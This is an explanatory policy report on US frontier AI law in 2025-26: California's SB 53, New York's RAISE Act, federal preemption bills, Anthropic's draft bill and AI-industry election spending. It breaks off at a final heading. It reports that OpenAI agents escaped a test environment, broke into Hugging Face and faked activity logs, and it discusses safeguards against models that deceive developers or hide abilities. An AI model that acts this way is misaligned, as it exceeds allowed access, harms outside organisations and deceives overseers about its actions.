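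SB 53 leaves the objection about size unresolved. It uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047, and its main duties apply only to companies with high revenue, so it covers even fewer developers. Wiener instead removed the heaviest duties and penalties, which may have mattered more to Newsom than his veto message suggests. But Newsom had also asked for a law based on evidence, and SB 53 followed a report he had commissioned from a group of AI experts.

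### SB 53

The experts recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, justifies this approach on the grounds that governments know too little to prescribe safety measures but can't safely wait to act. It says they should therefore let developers choose their own measures, and make them disclose enough for officials to check the results and write better rules later.

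SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI met both tests when Newsom signed the law, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

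The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company identifies catastrophic risks, decides whether to release a model, protects unreleased weights and manages models it uses internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The developer decides how much risk is acceptable, and it can change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

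Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to that office. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Most categories of incident require actual harm. For example, the theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, a condition legislators added a week before the final vote.

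Employees who work on these risks can report a serious danger to the attorney general or a federal authority, and the company may not punish them for it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the law for protecting only these employees. Others can still use California's general whistleblower law, but it protects reports of illegal conduct, and an engineer may see something dangerous that isn't illegal.

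Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, of up to $1 million per violation. The penalties are for failing to publish, report, tell the truth or follow the framework, and victims can still sue under other laws. The San Francisco Public Press's figure of $20,000 a life for an accident that kills 50 people is therefore a little misleading. Oddly, the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. Smaller ones must also report incidents, but face no penalty under SB 53 if they don't.

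| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Banned if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | No ban; the developer publishes its risk assessment |
| Standard of safety | Reasonable care | The developer's own framework |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Dropped |
| Independent audit | Every year | Dropped; the developer describes its use of outside assessors |
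| Unredacted safety plan | Attorney general can demand it | No equivalent right |
| Incident reports | 72 hours; increased risk is enough | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk; usually only after harm |
| Checks on data-centre customers | Required | Dropped |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, and contractors and advisers working on risk | Employees working on risk |
| Supervisory board | Nine members | Dropped; a state department recommends updates |
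| Maximum penalty | 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost | $1 million per violation |
| Damages sought by the state | Yes | No |

An earlier, stricter 2025 version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, covered developers with revenue above $100 million and set a maximum penalty of $10 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) attributes the cuts to "opposition concerns". Wiener's staff told the San Francisco Public Press that they were unable to say who had requested individual changes.

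Anthropic supported the bill. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, and three other business associations, including TechNet, opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that companies privately complained of needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. OpenAI (2025) wrote to Newsom in August 2025 asking California to avoid duplicating other governments' requirements. It wanted the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

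This was a reasonable way to reduce paperwork, but a company can sign an agreement and not obey it. The final law includes a narrower version for incident reports, which lets a company follow a federal standard that California has recognised as at least equivalent. A company that chooses this option and breaks the federal standard also breaks California's law.

### New York's RAISE Act

Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. AI investors later spent heavily to keep Bores out of Congress. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It banned the release of any frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also let state officials read most of what developers redacted from their safety plans, and it required developers to report some incidents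 that only increased the risk of harm. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators had agreed to amend it. The agreed version follows California's law closely. It has no release ban, and the maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But it keeps a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and it creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The duties begin in January 2027.

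Illinois has since enacted a similar law, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus, across these laws and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, that developers should publish safety frameworks. The similarity weakens the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, although deadlines and definitions still differ.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that the company had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety commitments. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or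 hiding its abilities.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said its framework required the extra safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. The company admitted that the wording was ambiguous, but said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and had relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement.

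The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which had backed SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

The complaint had some merit, because OpenAI was interpreting its own rule in its own favour when a stricter reading could have delayed a product. SB 53 excuses false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but has no such exception for breaking a framework. A court would therefore have to decide what the framework required, and vague drafting would help the company that wrote it. SB 1047 addressed this vagueness by requiring safety plans to be objective and specific.

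The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had argued that without systematic checks, enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported.

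### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

Bauer-Kahan was speaking at a hearing about OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A state emergency official said at the hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Loss of control must be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, that can be reportable without any injury, and these agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But the deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and must not have happened in a test designed to provoke it.

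Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That is plausible, because the bill's definition of a safety incident included critical failures of technical controls and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. However, the state would have needed to show that the break-in increased the risk of mass casualties or of damage on a similar scale.

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, and it asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's own account of its policy, describes a further duty that the company "advocated in California". If a model under development or testing breaks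 through another organisation's security without permission and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information, the developer would have to give the victim "prompt written notice".

OpenAI backed SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Lehane's statement that the company "has supported" the law leaves out this timing.

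Critics suspected a commercial motive. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, said the new duties could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned Newsom that early-stage companies often cannot absorb compliance costs. But companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt from most of SB 53, and those that train smaller models are exempt from all of it, so the proposal would harm start-ups only if California extended the duties to them. The more immediate effect would be to make OpenAI's large rivals bear costs similar to its own, since OpenAI had already added such safeguards, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". Kimura accepted that the protections might be necessary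 anyway.

OpenAI made the request in the last days of the California legislature's session. On 9 September Lehane endorsed four other bills that had passed and were awaiting Newsom's decision, including one on standards for AI auditors and one on designating independent organisations to assess AI risks. None of the four amended SB 53. In November Ziosi still listed better reporting of serious incidents among the improvements California needed to make.

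### What the companies were opposing

Both states removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and reduced the penalties, but kept the requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents. This fits the view that developers mainly oppose liability and outside control over release. Most frontier developers already published safety plans voluntarily, so the publication requirement demanded little change from them.

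But the dispute over SB 53 shows that many objected to more than a release ban, audits and state claims for damages. By September 2025 the bill contained none of these, and several business associations still opposed it or demanded further changes. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, continued to argue that states should regulate harmful uses instead of telling developers how to build technology. The California Chamber of Commerce even resisted a requirement to explain redactions, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

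The developers also disagreed about which controls were worst. In July 2024 Anthropic was willing to accept liability after a catastrophe but wanted less state enforcement beforehand. Meta saw responsibility for other people's modifications to its models as a threat to its whole practice of publishing weights. OpenAI focused on who should make the rules, and in 2025 it requested changes that would have reduced California's role even in a disclosure law.

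OpenAI has since moved furthest toward supporting regulation. Lehane supports independent audits in a Massachusetts bill, mandatory federal safety requirements and shared standards for when development should "slow or stop". Those standards could restrict a release as much as SB 1047 would have. He does not say whether a regulator or the developer would decide that a model had failed to meet the standards, or whether the state could sue for damages if the developer released it anyway.

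## The effort to override state AI laws in Washington

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only as long as Congress allows, because a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, state laws that it conflicts with or expressly displaces. Developers and investors favor preemption because one vote in Congress could remove duties that they would otherwise have to fight state by state. The first attempts, in 2025, offered no federal rules in return. The 2026 bills included federal rules, and the dispute moved to how strong those rules should be.

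### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws regulating AI, as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. General laws, such as those against fraud, would still have applied. The Senate was using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes matters unrelated to taxing and spending, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a funding condition. States that wanted a share of $500 million in new broadband money would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws.

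Developers would have given up nothing in exchange for the ban on state AI laws. Andreessen Horowitz and trade groups for the large technology companies supported it, and OpenAI had proposed in March 2025 that companies voluntarily cooperating with the federal government get relief from state laws. Anthropic opposed the ban. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* describes a June essay in which Amodei asked Congress to write transparency rules instead of freezing state regulation for a decade.

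Forty attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors also objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who wanted to protect a Tennessee law against AI imitations of musicians, negotiated a five-year version of the ban with Cruz, then abandoned it and proposed removing the provision. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Opposition to the ban was smaller than that vote suggests, because its supporters, including Cruz, also voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed. Late in 2025, Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill and failed again.

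### The executive order of December 2025

Trump then tried to act without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the US attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them.

A president can't cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. Congress has passed hardly any AI statutes that a state law could conflict with. The constitutional argument is that states may not unduly burden interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pork sales even though most of the pork came from farms in other states. SB 53 is also easier to defend because it treats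 Californian developers no better than others.

The order imposed no requirements on developers, but it gained them little, since New York and Illinois still enacted their frontier AI laws afterward. The threat of a lawsuit may have discouraged other states from writing such laws, though that effect is hard to measure.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a bill to preempt state AI laws needed support from Democrats. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, tried for months to find a Democratic partner before Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, according to the legal research group LawAI. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, were one of her motives.

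On 4 June 2026 the two released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. The overridden laws would have included the frontier AI laws, California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of the state's law on marking AI-generated content.

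In return, developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits twice a year. Violations of the safety requirements would have cost up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could have enforced the federal standards. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that private firms would have done the audits after a model was trained, and that no agency could have blocked a release.

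Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that unions and consumer groups also opposed it. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum standard set by states into a federal maximum. ARI was already running ads against it in Trahan's home state. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft gave up state protections "for nothing in return". Her claim goes too far, since SB 53, unlike the draft, requires no audits and has much lower maximum penalties for a violation that continues for weeks.

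### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan revised the draft for seven weeks and introduced its provisions on AI safety as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. It had three sponsors from each party. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
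- A developer that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned over $50 million in the past three years has to publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year to check that it did.
- Above $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue, a developer also has to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

A test that counts spending covers heavily funded companies that don't have many customers yet, which SB 53's revenue test would miss. The incident rule is also stricter than California's because it counts loss of control over a model even if nobody gets hurt. A developer would therefore probably have to report a case like the break-in at Hugging Face.

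An auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, while a licensed verifier has to judge, at least every six months, whether the framework and safeguards are good enough for the expected benefits of the company's models to outweigh their catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to measure either the benefits or the risk. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, likes the bill because it lets competing verifiers improve their methods instead of fixing one test in law. The Commerce Department would have to revoke the licence of a verifier whose verified models proved inadequately protected, unless the developer had ignored the verifier's advice. The threat of losing a licence matters because injured people could sue a verifier only over wilful misconduct.

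Under the bill, a developer must respond in writing to each correction a verifier recommends or pay up to $1 million a day, but later regulations would determine when the developer must make the correction.

If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order stopping its development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, without advance notice if the danger was too urgent to give it. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. The penalty for disobeying an order would be up to $10 million a day, and anyone who disobeyed wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The developer could go to court only after the final order, except to bring constitutional claims.

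This is the bill's heaviest burden on developers, but the same part also protects them. No federal official, including the president, could use any other power to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That limit might have stopped the Commerce Department's order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to take two models offline, depending on the reasons the department gave. It would probably not have stopped the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, which was based on supply chain security.

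The preemption clause covers disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their child safety, consumer protection and civil rights laws, and people could still sue a developer for negligence. A state could probably even ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, as SB 1047 would have done, because the clause does not mention bans. But the three-year limit is gone, so the preemption would last until Congress repealed it. The bill forbids "new substantive obligations", and a court might have to decide whether "new" exempts existing laws.

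The narrower clause won over some opponents. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had opposed the June draft but endorsed this bill, according to Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to preemption and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers to report violations.

### The Senate talks

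Senators were negotiating separately in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, describes a bill under discussion between Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would impose a duty of care on the most advanced AI developers, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

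A duty of care could cost developers more than the FRONTIER Act's disclosure duties. A company can write a lenient framework and follow it perfectly, but a court applying a duty of care could still find its precautions inadequate. The added cost would depend on who could sue and what they could claim, and the negotiators had not published a text.

They disagreed over who should test the models, and Klobuchar insisted on a role for government experts. Cruz had already cancelled a committee vote on AI legislation before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. Trump's opposition to regulation made agreement harder, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by mid-September the chance to act before the November elections had almost gone. The only AI measure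 with a plausible chance of passing before then was a weak measure on electricity costs (News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026)).

### The White House's voluntary framework

The White House meanwhile relied on developers' cooperation. In early June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, with a focus on cybersecurity. The self-regulatory accord with six frontier developers followed in September.

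No agency can fine a developer for refusing a voluntary review, and the president can end the programme without asking Congress. The reviews also do not displace state law, so taking part does not exempt developers from SB 53.

Some of these promises could become enforceable indirectly, for instance through the FTC's power over deceptive advertising. A federal agency can also make a review a condition of buying a model. If a large developer includes federal reviews in its published safety framework, California's SB 53 requires it to go through with them. Preemption without a federal replacement would remove that state requirement.

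A company may not feel free to refuse a "voluntary" review after seeing the Commerce Department force a competitor's models offline. But that pressure doesn't give the public a right to know what the review found.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic published policy proposals that supported giving the government power to block dangerous deployments. Quartz (2026) reported that the company opposed preempting state rules unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as those proposals. Anthropic then circulated a confidential bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The bill differs from the FRONTIER Act mainly in how much discretion it gives the government.

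| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need a licence, which the Commerce Department can revoke | Register with the department and certify themselves |
| Standards for evaluators | The department sets and updates them | The department has no power to set them |
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, at the department's request |
| How a court decides | Overturns a final order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful | Decides every question "without deference" to the department |
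| State laws on disclosure, audits and incidents | Overridden | Overridden |
| State suspension of a model over catastrophic risk | Not mentioned | Barred |

The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

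Safety advocates criticized the draft. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that a court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it available. Hashim (2026) quotes both in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* and adds that only Congress, not the states or the Commerce Department, could strengthen the rules later.

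Calvin also thinks the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model. This is plausible, because a state can currently pass a law banning a release or seek an injunction under its general laws, and the draft would prevent both when the reason was catastrophic risk. The imminence requirement is another problem. If a company is about to publish the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, officials may be unable to show that an attack is close until it is too late to stop the release.

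The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is a reasonable argument for having a judge rule first. Hashim accepts that the company is protecting itself from "a capricious executive branch", and finds the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on security, escaped models and the automation of AI research. But a court can act urgently and still give some weight to the government's technical evidence, and Congress can protect companies from abuse without letting evaluators certify themselves.

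Anthropic at first called the contents of its leaked draft bill "sensible policies". After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, notes that the episode was awkward for a company known for seeking tough rules. The draft does add outside evaluations that SB 53 lacks. But in June Anthropic had wanted federal rules to override state rules only if the federal rules were rigorous, and evaluators without standards are a weak replacement for state rules.

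### The burden of many state laws

Supporters of preemption want a single set of rules. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, contrasts its uniform standards with a "fifty-state patchwork" in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). So far, the state laws on frontier safety are similar. A developer that reports an incident within New York's deadline will usually meet California's longer one as well. Filing two forms is a nuisance, but the developer can comply with both laws.

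The argument is stronger as a prediction. If ten states each licensed their own auditors and required their own tests, developers would have to repeat much of their work ten times, and the results might not be comparable. States also regulate training data, content labels and automated decisions, and their laws in those areas differ more. In that case, even someone who wanted strict regulation would have reason to want a federal standard.

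Opponents reply that preemption can remove state rules without replacing them. Their best evidence is the moratorium proposed in 2025. Under the House version, California and New York could not have enforced SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and Congress has still not passed a frontier AI law. General law would still have applied to developers, but it doesn't require a company to publish a safety plan or report a near-miss.

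Even the FRONTIER Act would leave gaps. Its ban on state rules would take effect as soon as it became law, but developers would have at least a year to publish their federal frameworks and would not have to hire a verifier until a year or more after the first licence. The ban would also protect every AI developer, including those too small for the federal duties. A state could not, for example, make the developer of a small but dangerous biology model disclose its catastrophic risks. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it ignored small specialised models.

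Congress could close both gaps by keeping state laws in force until the federal duties begin, and by overriding them only for developers that the federal law covers. It could also set a national minimum and let states go further, as it does for medical privacy. Companies would still have to follow the strictest state, so they would gain much less. The number of companies that supported a federal law on those terms would show whether they mainly want uniform rules or weaker ones.

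### After the November elections

Congress had enacted none of these bills by early December 2026. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no progress on the FRONTIER Act since the House sent it to two committees the day it was introduced. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced.

*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) explains that Democrats won the midterm elections and will control both chambers of Congress from January. Thune will therefore lose control of the Senate's agenda, and Cruz will lose control of its Commerce Committee. House Democrats rejected even a three-year preemption of state AI laws in June, so developers will probably have to accept stricter federal duties to get preemption. But Trump can still veto a bill, and Democrats would need Republican votes to override him. Smith expects the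 patchwork of state laws to continue, but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard.

Technology shares lost about $2.5 trillion in the days after the elections, a fall that Smith links to the result. Investors had data centre construction to worry about as well as safety rules, since the new Congress will influence both. Some investors had tried to shape the result through Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigns for a single national AI standard.

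## Election spending by AI investors and companies, 2025 to 2026

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not donate to candidates or coordinate with them. It launched in August 2025, weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's spending bill. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Fortune (2025), it announced $100 million to support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose politicians it saw as holding back the AI industry. Anthropic and some of its employees later helped fund a rival network, Public First, which supports candidates who want stronger rules.

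### How Leading the Future works

The Leading the Future network wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of writer Molly White's spending tracker, which uses election filings, lists four committees. The lead committee collects most of the donations and passes money on to Think Big, which spends it on Democratic races, and American Mission, which spends it on Republican candidates. This lets the same donors influence races in both parties. Building the Future, which supports candidates who favour data centres, began advertising only in mid-October 2026. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, campaigns against strict regulation and doesn't have to name its donors.

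The founders modelled the network on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and the two share a strategist. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and supporting allies and potential allies in both parties. In 2024 Fairshake campaigned against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who had raised concerns about cryptocurrency, and claimed credit when he lost. If other senators conclude that opposing the industry is too risky, the super PAC gains their votes without spending anything on their races.

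The advertisements do not have to mention AI. Before the Texas primary in March 2026, American Mission spent about $372,000 on one that called Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress, a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". Its closest reference to AI was Gober's support for technology investment to "defeat China", The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Gober won the nomination. His win is weak evidence of what those voters think of AI laws, but he knows who paid for the advertisement.

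### What it raised and spent

Four people gave $75 million of the $80.8 million that Citation Needed finds in the committees' filings. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million in August 2025 and another $12.5 million in February 2026. Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million in September 2025. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data analysis company Palantir, was another early backer.

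Leading the Future claimed to have raised much more than it reported in its filings. After announcing $100 million, it said it had raised $125 million when its filings showed about $50 million (Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*). By April 2026 it was claiming more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Unpaid pledges probably explain part of the gap, because Andreessen and Horowitz paid half of their $50 million only in February and the Brockmans never paid the second half of theirs. The claims may also include donations to Build American AI, which the committees' filings don't cover.

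The Leading the Future network spent far less than it raised. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) puts its spending at $28.4 million by mid-October 2026. Citation Needed's later total is $37.6 million across 50 races, and the network finished the elections with just over $20 million left. Those two amounts leave about $23 million of the disclosed donations unexplained. Some of that money went to a committee supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, according to WYSU (2026). Staff and consultants could account for some of the rest.

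The filings also contain little information about who received the money. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's investigation. A committee has to report whom it pays, but if it pays a new company with no public presence, outsiders can't see which consultants or broadcasters that company then pays. A watchdog group alleges that this arrangement breaks federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not answer Sledge's request for comment.

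### Public First and other committees

Public First also has a separate committee for each party. Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who criticised the Obernolte-Trahan draft as president of ARI, leads Jobs and Democracy PAC. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, leads Defending Our Values. The parent organisation, a nonprofit called Public First Action, said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). Like Build American AI, it doesn't have to name its donors, and it hasn't named most of them. The network's super PACs had spent $23.3 million by 22 October, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

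Anthropic disclosed a gift of $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026. It said that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" and that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing regulation. Anthropic had barred the use of the money to influence federal elections, but it disclosed this only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Before then, news outlets had widely assumed that the money would pay for campaign advertisements, and neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected them.

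The restriction probably matters less than it seems, because Anthropic's $20 million can pay for public education, which frees other donors' money for campaigns. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Anthropic's employees also gave more than $3 million directly to the lead super PAC, including $1 million from Amodei.

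Citation Needed notes that some critics suspect Anthropic of promoting policies that would help its business. Like any large developer, Anthropic could gain from rules that newcomers can't afford to follow, although its prospectus warned that the same policies might slow its growth.

Several smaller committees joined the side favouring regulation. Technology workers fund the Guardrails Alliance, which had spent $1.2 million by mid-October against candidates whom Leading the Future supported. Another new committee, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million of spending that month. Public First gave a further $3 million to a super PAC supporting the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53.

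Meta set up its own committees to spend on state politics. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, lists Forge the Future in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois. It puts Meta's spending at $1.9 million, but also lists two dormant committees, American Tech Excellence with $45 million and a California committee with $20 million. Even unspent, that money could make state legislators hesitate to regulate AI.

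AI developers, executives and investors had given over $180 million to political groups by September, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). That total counts donations, not spending. It also includes Anthropic's money, so it does not measure opposition to regulation. *Corporate mercenary is a bipartisan profession* (Legum and Crosby, 2026) reports that AI executives and companies gave $42 million to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC. That is more than Leading the Future spent on all its races, and Trump can veto any AI bill.

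### The race in New York's 12th district

Leading the Future's most expensive target was Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran in the 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat representing central Manhattan. By 19 February, the network had spent $1.1 million on television advertisements and messages attacking him, and Public First's Democratic committee was putting $450,000 into supporting him (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race*, 2026). By the vote on 23 June, AI committees had spent about $8 million against Bores and $19 million for him (Rogelberg, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, 2026).

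Sledge gives a lower total of $21.3 million because he counts only the two main networks. Citation Needed's figures for them add up to almost the same total, with $8.2 million from Leading the Future and $13.2 million from Public First. Rogelberg also counts other committees that supported Bores. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists two of these, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC, which together had spent about $2.5 million by early June. They probably explain much of the nearly $6 million difference between Rogelberg's total and Sledge's. Dream NYC's largest donor was an Anthropic employee.

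Micah Lasher, a state assemblyman whom neither network supported, won with 39 per cent of the vote, and Bores came second. Lasher told the two AI companies on election night, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

The attack advertisements may not have caused Bores's defeat. Observers already expected Lasher to win, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million to support Lasher's campaign. AI committees also spent more than twice as much for Bores as against him. Nathan Calvin of Encode noted that Leading the Future did not celebrate the result, and suggested that the group knew it had not caused Bores's loss (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)).

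The result also failed to give Leading the Future a friendlier congressman. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too, promised to pursue the same agenda as Bores, and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The network may still have gained something, because Bores had already written an AI law and got it passed, and would probably have been a more effective opponent in Congress. But Bores told Sledge that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

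### Donors who pulled back

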